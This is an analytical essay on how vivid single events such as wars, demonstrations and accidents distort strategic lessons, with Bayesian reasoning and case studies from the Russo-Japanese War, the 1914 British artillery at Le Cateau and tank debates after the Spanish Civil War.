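# How striking wars, demonstrations and accidents mislead strategists about AI

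## What one striking event can and cannot show

A demonstration event is a single, widely noticed war, test, product release or accident that people take as evidence of what a technology can do. Examples include a computer program's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijani drones destroyed Armenian armour on camera. Governments, armed forces and companies rely on such events partly because they have little other evidence. Large wars are rare and cannot be run as experiments, and a new technology may have had only one public trial when someone has to decide whether to pay for it. Learning from single events is therefore unavoidable and often reasonable, but people can read too much or too little into them, or draw the wrong lesson.

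A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Writers on AI safety use "warning shot" for a limited AI accident or alarming result that they expect to prompt stronger precautions. Public policy scholars use "focusing event" for a sudden event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda.

### Scope and size

Observers overgeneralize when they apply a lesson beyond the conditions in which the event occurred. *Desert Storm and the Lessons of Learning* (Collins, 1992) gives a fairly clear example in Douglas MacArthur's faith in bombers. By its account, MacArthur was short of ground troops in the Second World War and used long-range bombers to great effect against the Japanese. In 1950 bombers did well again, against relatively heavy North Korean formations, and MacArthur predicted the same success if China entered the Korean War. But Chinese troops were lighter and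 more flexible, and they moved at night. The American Eighth Army and X Corps suffered for the miscalculation. MacArthur was right that bombers had worked twice, but he didn't account for the kind of enemy they had worked against.

*History Has No Lessons for You* (Stieb, 2024) gives a more recent case. After the American troop surge of 2007 partly succeeded in Iraq, David Petraeus and other advocates of counter-insurgency used its momentum to argue for the same approach in Afghanistan. But Afghanistan's insurgency was dispersed and rural, unlike the urban one in Iraq's more modernized society, and Afghanistan had a weaker central government and a border that offered the Taliban a safe haven. The surge had also benefited from Sunni communities in Iraq turning against al-Qaeda at the same time, which planners could not make happen again.

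Overreaction means changing a belief or a policy by more than the evidence in the event warrants, and underreaction means changing it by less. Since both terms cover policies as well as beliefs, it helps to distinguish a lesson drawn, which is a conclusion someone reaches from an event, from a lesson applied, which is a change in what an organization does. The two can differ greatly. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (RAND, 1966), Andrew Marshall observed that Soviet officers debated doctrine at length in the middle 1950s and altered it somewhat, while the forces barely changed. Under Stalin, doctrine had stagnated, at least in the military journals, while the state launched its atomic and missile programmes. Marshall was not tracing reactions to any one event, but his observation is a good reason not to predict what an organization will do from what its officers write.

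The same actor can draw too wide a conclusion from an event and also respond too weakly to it. Officials in a defence ministry might watch drones wreck a column of tanks that had no working air defence, conclude that tanks are obsolete everywhere, and then go on ordering the same tanks with the same air defences as before. Their conclusion is too wide because the footage shows nothing about well-protected tanks, and their response is too weak because the footage did justify buying better protection. They may still, by luck, end up better off than a neighbour who believed the same thing and scrapped every tank.

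### Which events people learn from

*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) begins to explain why experienced people draw such broad conclusions from one case. It starts from the observation that decision-makers fit new information into beliefs they already hold. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, thought this was often sensible, since nobody should revise a well-supported theory for every stray fact, but he judged that scholars and officials err more by being too closed to new information than by being too open. He extended this account in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

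On that view, people should usually underreact, so it is puzzling that they draw sweeping lessons from one war. Jervis also offered a possible explanation. When contrary information arrives bit by bit, people can explain away each piece or add a small exception to what they believe. When the same information arrives all at once, the contradiction is much harder to miss and a major rethink becomes more likely. A short, decisive war delivers its information all at once, unlike ten years of exercise reports.

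An event that has broken through in this way then becomes an analogy for later ones. The 1976 book names four things that govern how strongly it does so, which Domsalla, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, a set of study notes, quotes:

- whether the person experienced the event at first hand
- whether it came early in the person's adult life or career
- whether it had important consequences for the person or the nation
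- whether the person knows a range of other international events that suggest different readings

Most of what makes an event influence a strategist has little to do with how good a guide it is. A general's age during one war has no bearing on how well that war predicts the next. When North Korea invaded the South, Harry Truman thought first of Japan's invasion of Manchuria, though Jervis notes that he could equally have compared it to nineteenth-century European wars in which Washington had no stake. Anthony Eden had left the British government because of his views, and later events had proved him right. Jervis suspects that this made Eden readier to see Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser as another Hitler. Yet Jervis argues that Hitler's career does not change the probability that some other state is an aggressor whom others must meet by force. That seems right about the probability itself but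 slightly too strong about an observer's estimate of it, which may reasonably shift a little with one more case.

Stieb sees the same process in Washington after September 11, 2001. The attacks depended on American intelligence failures and a good deal of luck, but afterward the George W. Bush administration, like most Americans, overestimated the likelihood of catastrophic terrorism with weapons of mass destruction.

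The other half of the account is that people learn how an event came out and pay much less attention to why. According to the passages Domsalla quotes, after a success they seldom ask what the policy's downsides were, whether another policy would have worked better, or whether it succeeded mostly by luck. The lessons they draw are therefore "superficial and overgeneralized". Collins counts the successful covert operation in Guatemala in 1954 as the inspiration for the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba seven years later. Norway stayed out of the First World War and expected to stay out of the Second in the same way. When that went badly, it drew the lesson that helped take it into NATO.

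Organizations also distort lessons. Marshall noted that they tend to institutionalize them, that these lessons are often "unwarranted generalizations" from one especially pleasant or unpleasant episode, and that organizations then cite past experience as supposed proof that some alternative is impossible. An organization's interests can keep it from learning a lesson at all. According to the 1976 book, the American air force would predictably learn little from the Second World War about the limits of strategic bombing, because it was committed to its independence and to a mission that would justify that independence.

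Johnson and Tierney (2019) disagree with the view that success misleads most. In *Bad World*, they argue from a large body of psychological experiments that bad events weigh more heavily on judgement than equally large good ones, and that states therefore learn more from failures than from successes. Both views can hold, because Johnson and Tierney also say that people favour positive information when it is about themselves. A government could therefore repeat its own triumphs too readily and also dwell on disasters, and neither habit would make the lessons it draws more accurate.

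Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, described the availability heuristic, which would produce much of this. People using it judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people about five consonants that all appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Of these people, 105 thought most of the consonants were more common as the first letter, which fits the fact that words are easier to recall by their first letter.

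It is harder to say how regularly statesmen behave like this. Dan Reiter tested a related theory statistically on the alliances of small powers, and Levy (1994) asked in *Learning and foreign policy* whether leaders learn from history at all.

### How far one victory should move a belief

Attaching conditions to every lesson is not enough. Stieb points out that a lesson specific enough to be true of one war has little value for another, while a lesson general enough to fit many wars is usually banal. If policymakers insist on having lessons, he suggests they hold them in "cautious, probabilistic terms". Probability theory offers a way to do that.

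Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds are the odds on a claim before the event, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the event is if the claim is true than if it is false.

An analyst might start by giving a 20% chance to the claim that a new weapon is decisive in general, against strong opponents as well as weak ones. Ideally that figure comes from the base rate in a reference class, which is a set of comparable past cases. Here the reference class might be all the weapons that enthusiasts once called decisive. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

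Now an army with the weapon wins a war. The probability of that victory was 0.9 if the weapon is decisive, and still 0.45 if it is not, because the loser was weak and might well have lost anyway. The Bayes factor is 0.9 / 0.45 = 2, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. The analyst should take the weapon more seriously than before, but should still think it is probably not decisive in general.

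The result depends heavily on the 0.45, the probability that an army without a decisive weapon would have won anyway. Someone who looks only at the outcome never estimates this probability, and in effect assumes that such an army would hardly ever have won. If the probability were 0.1 instead, the Bayes factor would be 9, and the belief would rise from 20% to 69%. The calculation illustrates Jervis's complaint about neglected causes.

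A defeat would have been much more informative. Its probability was 0.1 if the weapon is decisive and 0.55 if it is not, so the belief would have dropped from 20% to about 4%. The victory was weaker evidence because the opponent was weak, so there was a fair chance of winning even if the weapon is not decisive.

The same reasoning explains the error in drawing too broad a lesson from a victory. A victory over this weak opponent is about equally likely whether the weapon defeats everybody or only weak opponents. The Bayes factor between those two claims is therefore close to 1, and the victory, however vivid the footage, barely changes the odds between them.

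So far the analyst would have heard about the war whatever its result, but armies and manufacturers often choose what to publicize. Suppose an army uses the weapon in three separate engagements, each with the same chances as before, and releases film of one victory if it has any and nothing if it has none. If the analyst sees a film, the Bayes factor depends on how probable it was that the army would win at least once. That probability is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 if the weapon is decisive and 1 − 0.55³ = 0.834 if it is not, so the Bayes factor falls to 1.2.

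| Engagements behind the one film | Probability of a film if the weapon is decisive | Probability of a film if it is not | Bayes factor | Belief after seeing the film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.450 | 2.00 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.698 | 1.42 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.834 | 1.20 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.00 | 20% |

With ten engagements the film is worth practically nothing as evidence, although it is the same film.

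A small shift in belief can justify a large change in policy. Suppose better air defence costs 10 units, and facing a decisive weapon without it would cost 40. If the chance of facing such a weapon rises from 20% to 33%, the expected loss rises from 8 units to about 13, and the defence becomes worth buying. Jervis argued similarly that officials deciding how suspicious to be of other states have to weigh how much harm each mistake would do as well as how likely it is, and may reasonably prefer to err on the side of fear. So a large purchase after one war does not by itself prove overreaction. Officials seldom do such sums, though, and psychologists have had to study in the laboratory how people revise their beliefs in practice.

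### Four questions, and the trouble with hindsight

An analyst can examine any actual case by asking separately what observers saw, what they inferred, what they did, and what later evidence showed.

What observers see of an event depends on its conditions and on who selected the pictures. It can be hard to establish what they inferred from it. *History, Learning, and International Relations*, an essay from E-International Relations, describes the usual sequence as an event, an explanation, a lesson, and the lesson's application to a situation that seems similar. But political actors also reason backwards, invoking lessons to sell policies they favour for other reasons. A commander who demands more aircraft after somebody else's air victory may have demanded them the year before, in which case the war changed the commander's argument but not the belief behind it. Budgets and orders are better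 evidence of what observers did than speeches are.

What later evidence shows about an event depends on when one looks. President Bush proclaimed success in Iraq soon after the fall of Saddam Hussein in 2003. The E-International Relations essay notes that almost twenty years later the usual verdict was that the intervention had been a disaster, though the essay also cites polling in which Americans split 48% to 43% on whether using force had been wrong.

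Later evidence also makes it easy to judge analysts unfairly. The analyst who moved from 20% to 33% reasoned correctly but, if the figures are sound, will still find two times in three that the weapon was not decisive. A colleague who jumped to 95% on the same evidence will appear to have been right one time in three. Jervis warned that a view later proved wrong may have had as much evidence behind it at the time as the correct one, or more. In his example, Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but Churchill fitted ambiguous evidence into his own theory just as Chamberlain did, rather than weighing each Nazi action with an open mind. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls that Jervis was critical of American policymaking but empathized with the people who had to make the decisions and avoided simplistic second-guessing.

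A decision's outcome does not always reflect the quality of the reasoning behind it. France built the Maginot Line on a sound reading of the First World War, in which the defence had held a decisive advantage on the Western Front, but changes in military technology then made that lesson out of date. John F. Kennedy was arguably more cautious in the Cuban missile crisis because of Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, though the E-International Relations essay calls the book's explanation of 1914 incorrect.

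A fairer test compares what observers concluded with what they could have known then, such as whether the loser was weak and whether anyone pointed that out. Jervis advised decision-makers to decide what would count for and against their theories before events occur. Where they left no such record, a contemporary who watched the same event and disagreed is often the best substitute.

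## The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the armies of 1914

The Russo-Japanese War suits that test well. Officers from many armies observed it, published their conclusions and argued over them, and nine years later most of those armies were at war. Japan and Russia fought over Korea and Manchuria. Few outsiders expected Japan to win, since Russia had almost three times the population, but Russia lost every large land battle.

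In an article for HistoryNet, the historian Rob Citino describes one of those battles, at Nanshan in May 1904. The Russians held a ring of hills with trenches, machine guns, minefields, searchlights and a double fence of barbed wire. Their artillery stood behind the hills, out of the enemy's sight, and used indirect fire, then very new, in which gunners aim with the help of observers who can see the target. Three Japanese divisions charged nine times in one day. They made no headway until one division waded through the bay, supported by gunboat fire, and got far enough forward that the Russian commander ordered a retreat.

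Every great power sent observers. The American army sent eight, including John J. Pershing, who later commanded the American forces in France. They saw Port Arthur after the Japanese siege and watched the battle of Mukden from the front lines, according to Yang's review of *Other People's Wars*, Brent Sterling's book on how the American military studied four foreign conflicts. Their reports filled five volumes and 1,800 pages, according to DVIDS, the American military's media service.

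### The same battles, opposite lessons

Officers who believed that modern firepower had made frontal attacks hopeless could find proof in the same Manchurian battles as officers who believed that brave enough infantry would always get through. The figures below are from Citino.

| Battle | Evidence that fire stops infantry | Evidence that determined infantry wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nanshan, May 1904 | Japan lost nearly 5,000 men on a very small field | The Russians gave up the hills the same day |
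| Port Arthur, August 1904 to January 1905 | The first assault cost over 18,000 casualties and took only a few outlying forts | The fourth assault took the hill overlooking the harbour, and the fortress later surrendered |
| Mukden, February and March 1905 | Japan suffered 75,000 casualties | 270,000 attackers drove 330,000 defenders from their trenches |

A French study concluded that even very brave troops, under a commander willing to sacrifice any number of them, could hardly ever break a front that had powerful weapons and field defences. By contrast, Ian Hamilton, the lead observer for the British Indian Army, reported that disciplined and determined infantry would always win, even against entrenchments, according to RealClearHistory's *Bias, Rejection of Military History Stunts Growth*. Hamilton had travelled with the army advancing north from Korea, which was beating badly led Russian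 troops in the field. He had not seen the assaults on Port Arthur, where wire and machine guns stopped the same kind of infantry. RealClearHistory attributes his report to an infantryman's unconscious bias. That may be so, but the battles he happened to see could explain most of his conclusion.

Citino asks readers to imagine a European staff officer looking back on the war in 1910. The side that kept attacking and accepted the casualties had won, so the officer would probably resolve to be just as stubborn. This is a fair defence of the generals' good faith, but the officer's inference is weak. By Citino's own account, the Japanese assaults worked less by forcing the Russians out than by making their commanders inclined to withdraw. Japan would probably have won such victories whether determined infantry could break any modern defence or only one whose commander gave way early, so even a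 series of them was weak evidence for the first claim over the second.

Jonathan Bailey, a historian and retired British general, argues that the Japanese succeeded only where Russian morale collapsed. His 2006 chapter, "Military History and the Pathology of Lessons Learned", which the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, quotes at length, says this let some observers report that the defence was powerful and others that it was bound to yield to the attacker's will. Bailey adds that the Japanese learned from their losses and came to attack more like the German stormtroops of 1917 than the infantry of 1914. Any observer who went home recommending the massed charge was therefore recommending a tactic that the Japanese had begun to give up.

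Officers could also conclude in favour of the offensive without generalizing from Manchuria. Overt Defense's *Why is it so Hard to Learn from Wars?* summarizes an essay by William Fuller that identifies two opposite fallacies. In "linear projection", readers of the war took the bayonet charges as further proof of their existing beliefs about morale. In the "significant exception", others decided the war was too unusual to offer lessons for Europe. The German theorist Friedrich von Bernhardi thought differences of scale and geography made Manchuria largely irrelevant, and he still expected a short European war of aggressive manoeuvre.

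Bernhardi's mistake is more awkward because he was paying attention to conditions, which is the usual cure for overgeneralization. But a difference in conditions matters only if it changes how the result came about. Barbed wire and machine guns work much the same way in Flanders as in Manchuria. If anything, more troops in less space would leave fewer open flanks and make a deadlock more likely.

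Some observers drew lessons about their own societies instead. The French general Oscar de Négrier, who had been in Manchuria, thought that education and upbringing had made Frenchmen timid, and the German colonel Wilhelm Balck worried that city life was degrading the species. Japan's victory over Russia was poor evidence for either claim.

### Indirect fire and the guns at Le Cateau

Bailey argues more broadly that observers spotted nearly every important tactical lesson, but that armies mostly failed to act on these "clear auguries of the future of warfare" because of intrigue, social attitudes, orthodoxy and wishful thinking. The main example is British artillery.

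After 1905 younger British officers pressed the army to adopt indirect fire. Senior officers, including Colonel E. S. May, resisted, partly because hiding one's guns seemed a less honourable way to fight. Bailey gives Colonel John Headlam a key role in blocking the change. On August 26, 1914, Headlam, by then a brigadier general, commanded the artillery of the 5th Division, part of the British II Corps, which had turned to face the pursuing Germans at Le Cateau in northern France. He placed five brigades of guns in exposed positions, 50 to 200 metres from the infantry's front line. Two battery commanders thought their positions untenable and moved their guns behind cover, but Headlam ordered them back. After eight hours of bombardment the British had lost the battle. Headlam's later history of the Royal Artillery for 1860–1914 says only that indirect fire was impractical before the war.

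This wonderful story probably makes the case look more clear-cut than it was. The army had not simply rejected indirect fire. *British Artillery Fire Control*, an online history, states that the Royal Artillery went to war with a doctrine for using it. The War Office's *Field Artillery Training* (1914), issued that April, forbade officers to teach any principles but its own. However, *British Artillery*, from the same website, states that the indirect fire described in the manual was from guns behind a crest close to the front. The British had therefore published a narrow version of the lesson, but at least one division did not apply it in battle.

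The 5th Division also had little choice about where it fought. The official history, *Military Operations France and Belgium 1914* (Edmonds, 1933), describes it as more or less surprised, and obliged to accept battle on ground it had been holding only until it could slip away. One artillery brigade had time to dig in, but most of another could only camouflage its guns with corn. The same history notes that the Germans had far more artillery in action, so better-hidden British guns might have lost as well. Edmonds was not a neutral witness, because he had served at Le Cateau as chief of staff of another division.

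Not everyone agrees that the battle was a disaster. Boff (2019), in *Two Battles at Le Cateau, 1914 and 1918*, records that II Corps withdrew in the early afternoon and continued its retreat relatively undisturbed, and that the historian John Terraine counted the stand among the British army's most splendid feats of the war. Boff also puts the guns somewhat further back than Bailey does, at as little as 200 to 400 yards behind the infantry. The field artillery, though exposed, held off much larger numbers for hours with shrapnel, some of it fired at point-blank range. The Long, Long Trail's *The Retreat from Mons and the Battle of Le Cateau* adds that the gunners suffered heavily for it. One infantry battalion complained that its supporting guns were too far back and out of touch.

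Better evidence for Bailey comes from a less dramatic source, the notes II Corps wrote about its experience on October 12, less than seven weeks after the battle. Boff quotes the notes as recommending positions out of sight on reverse slopes, and as calling the stopping power of modern artillery, especially howitzers and heavy guns, the "most unexpected feature of the present war". Yet many foreign military attachés had watched Japanese 11-inch howitzers bombard Port Arthur in 1904. The officers who wrote the notes had no thesis about Manchuria to defend, and they were writing before anyone knew how the war would go.

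Britain's own war in South Africa, from 1899 to 1902, may explain why it was unexpected. Jones (2009) argues in *The Influence of the Boer War* that lessons from that war became the cornerstones of British tactics up to 1914. Many of them were improvements, but the Western Front Association's review of Jones's book *From Boer War to World War* singles out its account of how South Africa led the army to devalue both heavy artillery and indirect fire. Headlam had served there with distinction. Jervis lists first-hand experience among the things that make an event memorable, and here it seems to have outweighed a more recent and more relevant war that most British officers had only read about. On this account, British gunners were more open to lessons than Bailey suggests, but had learned too much from the less relevant war.

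### The lance and the battleship

Traditionalists in Britain brought back the cavalry lance in 1907, two years after the war in Manchuria ended, according to the Modern War Institute. Douglas Haig, who would command the British armies in France, believed that dismounting to use firearms would hurt cavalrymen's morale. At Le Cateau in 1914, the German cavalry fought on foot and the British Cavalry Division played no part, though Boff thinks cavalry was of some use in following up the German retreat in 1918.

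The American navy changed its mind as little as the British cavalry did, but unlike the cavalry, it claimed to have evidence. According to Yang, it took the war as confirmation of the naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan, who taught that fleets win by concentrating their capital ships, the largest and most heavily armed, and it dismissed more defensive approaches as bound to lose. Its officers saw little for themselves because the Japanese never let them near the waters off Port Arthur, so they relied on Japanese liaison officers and on foreign attachés with first-hand accounts. Yang allows that the lesson may have been correct. But officers who already believed Mahan and heard about the fighting mainly from the winners had not tested his doctrine much.

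American army officers took barely a year to conclude from the siege of Port Arthur that the navy's proposed base at Subic Bay in the Philippines was indefensible. They may have reached that conclusion more readily because the base was the navy's project rather than their own.

### The Balkan Wars

In 1912 and 1913 perhaps 1.5 million soldiers fought in the Balkans, with indirect fire, trenches, aerial reconnaissance and ruinous bayonet attacks. The American army sent one lieutenant, Sherman Miles, to observe the fighting. The historian Brian McAllister Linn, in an article for the Modern War Institute, calls Miles's reports clear, accurate and prescient. They described the appalling losses from attacking entrenched troops and the need for infantry, artillery and other arms to work together. The War Department had printed and circulated the Manchurian reports in 1907, but it never published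 Miles's.

The army's professional journals did little better. Until 1915, the *Infantry Journal*'s only coverage of the war was a five-page synopsis, a short translation from German and a few editorials. The cavalry's journal printed a few sentences. *The Field Artillery Journal* was still covering the war in late 1913, when it printed an article on artillery in the conflict.

Linn's main explanation is that the army was busy with a crisis on the Mexican border, and then the First World War began. He also thinks that a decade of reorganization had worn officers out, and that the branch schools, which sponsored the journals, were still trying to explain the last set of new methods to confused readers. Those who did write about the Balkans tended to find support for what they already believed. The *Infantry Journal*, which regularly lamented American unpreparedness, decided that the chief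 lesson was how fast Bulgaria had mobilized, while cavalry officers saw proof that cavalry mattered.

These reasons are unrelated to how informative the wars were. The wars were unusually valuable as evidence because they were a second case. Anyone who had dismissed Manchuria as too remote and too strange could now see different armies using similar weapons in Europe. But Miles noticed that the other foreign observers, who came from their countries' general staffs, were engrossed in maps and the movements of divisions and took little interest in the trenches. The neglect probably did the Americans little harm, since they did not join the First World War until 1917 and by then had nearly three years of fresher evidence.

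### How much of 1914 was a failure to learn?

The idea that armies ignored a warning from Manchuria owes much to hindsight. Greenwood (1996), in *The U.S. Army Military Observers with the Japanese Army*, points out that writers focused on it when they were trying to explain the slaughter in the trenches. Nordlund (2013), in a study of how the British public followed the war, warns that looking for "lessons not learned" means interpreting the Russo-Japanese War in light of 1914.

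Citino goes further and calls the idea that armies ignored the war laughable. In his account, staff officers studied the reports closely, knew about the firepower and the casualties, and applied what they had learned in the First World War. Citino has the stronger case that armies paid attention. But Bailey never denied that they did, and armies can study a war carefully and still draw a bad conclusion from it. The generals of 1914 expected severe losses, as the Manchurian figures should have led them to, and attacked anyway because they also expected that accepting those losses would bring victory. That second expectation rested on the Russian commanders' habit of retreating in Manchuria.

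In *Men against Fire* (Howard, 1984), the British military historian Michael Howard doubted that doctrine was mainly to blame. He put the worst losses down to "inefficiency, inexperience, and the sheer organizational problems" of combining fire and movement on such a scale. The battle of Le Cateau offers him some support, because two battalions there suffered heavy losses that better artillery doctrine would not have prevented. Boff describes how the order to stand and fight, issued at about three in the morning, took two hours to travel six miles to one division's headquarters and arrived as the Germans opened fire. One surprised battalion lost some 400 men. That afternoon another battalion never received the order to withdraw, and the Germans took 500 of its men prisoner.

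The Modern War Institute's article on Bailey finds Howard's claim slightly exaggerated, and cites Elizabeth Greenhalgh on the Somme, where British infantry still advanced in close ranks while the French beside them used better tactics. The Somme was fought in 1916, so it is weak evidence about the opening battles. More seriously, Howard's causes and Bailey's overlap. Indirect fire depends on observers, telephones and practised teamwork, and an army whose senior gunners had resisted it for years would naturally have little experience of combining fire with movement. Only a count of losses by cause could show how much each contributed, and neither Howard's judgement nor Bailey's story about Headlam is such a count.

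The British eventually learned how to attack an entrenched army. At Le Cateau in 1914, II Corps had about 23 guns for each mile of front. When the British Third Army attacked over much the same ground in October 1918, it had about 119 per mile, most of them firing indirectly. By then one of its corps had stated as a rule that infantry could not succeed against organized resistance without artillery or tanks, nearly the opposite of what Hamilton had reported from Manchuria.

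## Two verdicts against the tank: Spain in 1936–39 and the Middle East in October 1973

By 1918 armies were using tanks as well as artillery to break into trench lines, and they spent the next twenty years arguing over what else tanks could do. Cautious officers wanted to spread them among the infantry, while bolder ones wanted large tank formations that would break through and drive deep into the enemy's rear. Soviet theorists around Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky called this idea deep operations, and by 1936 the Red Army had four mechanized corps to carry it out. The Spanish Civil War was the first chance to see modern tanks in battle, and they did badly. They did badly again in the opening days of the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Both times, some observers concluded that cheap anti-tank weapons had beaten the tank.

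### A few hundred tanks in Spain

In July 1936 Francisco Franco and other generals rebelled against the Spanish Republic. Germany and Italy armed Franco's Nationalists, and the Soviet Union armed the Republic. Steven Zaloga's 1999 article in the *Journal of Slavic Military Studies*, reposted by Weapons and Warfare, lists 331 Soviet tanks by ship and date of arrival. Of these, 281 were T-26s and 50 were BT-5 "fast tanks". The T-26 was slow and thinly armoured but had a good 45 mm gun. Juntunen (1990), in *U.S. Army Attaches and the Spanish Civil War, 1936-1939*, repeats an older estimate of 900 to 1,000 tanks, but Zaloga's figure is more credible because he worked from Soviet military archives. The German and Italian tanks carried only machine guns and could not fight a T-26, but the Germans also sent a 37 mm anti-tank gun that could easily destroy one.

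The Republic's main tank brigade seldom had more than 60 tanks in its first winter and spring, and the infantry had not trained with them. At Seseña, south of Madrid, on October 29, 1936, the Soviet commander Paul Arman lost patience with the infantry and took his 15 tanks into the town alone. They shot up the garrison and roamed behind Nationalist lines for hours. Without tanks, the infantry could not fight its way in, and the attack failed. At Brunete in July 1937, two hidden anti-tank guns and two field guns stopped a tank battalion 500 to 600 metres short of a small town. One of the guns, in a church steeple, reportedly knocked out a dozen tanks.

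Soviet advisers had been saving their BT-5 tanks for a chance to show what fast tanks could do, and they used them at Fuentes de Ebro on October 13, 1937. The regiment received its orders at eleven the night before and learned two hours before the attack that it would carry infantry on its hulls. Nobody had time to scout the ground. Forty-eight tanks set off "like an express train", and many of the infantry fell off. The tanks came to a drop of three or four metres, found a way down, and got stuck in irrigated sugar cane under fire. The regiment lost 19 tanks.

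Even well-trained crews would have struggled to fight in large numbers. Only about one Soviet tank in three had a radio, and the radios hardly worked on the move, so commanders could barely control anything bigger than a company of about ten tanks. Such a force would probably have failed whether or not massing tanks was a good idea. Nobody in Spain had tried massed tanks, so the Bayes factor of the failure for or against the idea was close to 1.

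### What the observers concluded

A British attaché warned at the time that anyone with a little skill could use the war to "'prove' any preconceived theory". The battle of Brunete damaged the tank's reputation most, largely because the press covered it so heavily. Many commentators cited it as evidence that tanks could not restore movement to the battlefield. Even Basil Liddell Hart, the British writer who had campaigned for armoured forces, began to have doubts. His fellow campaigner J. F. C. Fuller blamed abysmal tactics rather than the tank.

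The German army agreed with Fuller. It did not think that a few tanks with poorly trained foreign crews, supporting poorly trained militia, revealed much about large armoured formations, and it carried on building them. Bernhardi had dismissed Manchuria in much the same way, but the argument was far better in 1937 because poor training and tiny numbers did help cause the failures. It also suited an army that already wanted tank divisions. Rehman (2026), in *A Little World War*, adds that Spain strengthened the German view that tanks must fight together with infantry, artillery and anti-tank guns, and sped up work on the heavier Panzer III and IV.

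Taking part in the war did not guarantee learning from it. Italy sent more than 80,000 soldiers, many times the German contingent. But according to Rehman, Italian officers sometimes filed combat reports that nobody analysed systematically, and in 1940 and 1941 Italian forces had the same weaknesses in logistics and coordination as in Spain.

French planners concentrated on the type of tank. They agreed with a General Duchêne, who wrote in July 1937 that light tanks had proved distinctly inferior to medium and heavy ones. He was right, but his finding didn't settle how an army should organize its heavier tanks.

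The American conclusions were rather good, given that most of the attachés who reported on tanks were in Paris and London. A June 1938 memorandum from the Army's Military Intelligence Division gave six reasons for the tanks' failure, including that commanders had used them in small numbers, without proper infantry and artillery support, and against villages and strongpoints that suited the defence. The attachés got some facts wrong. They reported Soviet T-28 medium tanks in Spain, for example, but Zaloga's list contains none. Still, they looked for causes as well as results, which Jervis thought people seldom do.

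### Why Moscow broke up its tank corps, and rebuilt them

Historians have broadly agreed that the Germans learned from Spain and the Soviets did not. Searle argues in *Ideology and Total War* that historians have oversimplified the war's role in European military debates, and the Soviet case, at least, is more complicated than the usual account.

Most of the many reports that Soviet officers sent home from Spain complained that tanks and infantry cooperated badly. A 1939 Red Army study expressed doubt that independent groups of tanks could break through well-prepared defences. It sensibly drew almost no conclusions about deep operations, because nobody in Spain had used large armoured formations. The General Staff wanted to keep planning for massed tanks with full artillery support. In 1938, after most of the Soviet tank fighting in Spain was over, the army enlarged its four mechanized corps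 and renamed them tank corps.

In November 1939 the Soviet army decided to disband its four tank corps. A commission under Grigory Kulik recommended replacing them with fifteen smaller motorized divisions (Glantz, 1990, *Soviet Operational Art and Tactics in the 1930s*). The army abolished the corps on January 15, 1940. Kulik, an artilleryman, had been in Spain, where he remarked after one costly attack that anti-tank guns could clear a battlefield of tanks as machine guns cleared it of infantry. Dmitry Pavlov, who had commanded the tank brigade there and now headed the army's tank directorate, supported the change. So did the defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, who had long wanted to hand the tanks to the infantry and cavalry and cited Spain as evidence.

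Two other causes look stronger than Spain, even with these three men involved. The first is Stalin's purge of the army. Tukhachevsky was among its first victims, in June 1937, and it went on to kill many of the officers who had developed deep operations. Defending their ideas became dangerous. Pavlov's own predecessor was among the dead, and Zaloga suggests that Pavlov sided with Voroshilov partly to avoid the same fate.

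The other cause was the invasion of eastern Poland in September 1939, when the Red Army sent in 4,120 armoured vehicles, more than twelve times as many tanks as it had sent to Spain in the whole war. They met almost no resistance. The army lost 42 vehicles in combat and about ten times as many to breakdowns in the first few days. Two of the tank corps took part, so the invasion was at least evidence about tank corps, but it was evidence that they needed mechanics, fuel and spare parts, which dividing them into smaller units would not provide.

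Soviet officers disagreed even about the lessons of a victory. In August 1939 Georgy Zhukov used armour to crush a Japanese force at Khalkhin-Gol in Mongolia. Zaloga thinks the victory encouraged the advocates of tank warfare. According to Glantz, attention focused on how long Zhukov took to win, and Zhukov had in any case used small brigades instead of a corps.

Glantz lists Spain among the causes of the November decision, because the tank specialists' experience there raised doubts about whether anyone could control large tank units or protect them from artillery. Rehman argues that the decision contradicted the experience in Spain, since it scattered tanks among the infantry, which had failed there. Rehman is right about the scattering, but the failure of small, unsupported groups did not show that large corps would succeed. Zaloga also points out that every successful army of the Second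 World War kept some tanks for close infantry support. Spain mostly gave Voroshilov an argument for something he already wanted, and the order of events suggests that it mattered less than the Polish campaign or the purge. The corps grew after Spain and disappeared within months of the Polish campaign, while the purge explains why so few officers objected.

The decision lasted about five months. In June 1940 German armoured divisions helped to defeat France in six weeks, and the Soviet leadership hurriedly ordered new mechanized corps. The plan called for 29 corps by 1942, each with 1,031 tanks, or nearly 30,000 tanks in all. The first Soviet mechanized corps, in the early 1930s, had 490 tanks each. Moscow had gone from no tank corps to a plan for 29 because of one foreign campaign. France was good evidence that large armoured formations could work, so Moscow was right to rebuild them, but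 the scale looks like an overreaction because the Red Army had neither the trained crews nor the workshops for such a force.

The Red Army could have learned a dull lesson about maintenance from Spain, one that would have held in any war. A T-26 needed a factory overhaul after 600 hours of running. By mid-December 1936 Arman's company had run its tanks for more than 800, and many no longer worked. Soviet officers reported the problem, but the army and the industrial ministries did little about it. When Germany invaded in June 1941, about 29% of Soviet tanks needed factory rebuilding, and the Red Army went on to lose far more tanks to breakdowns on the road than in combat.

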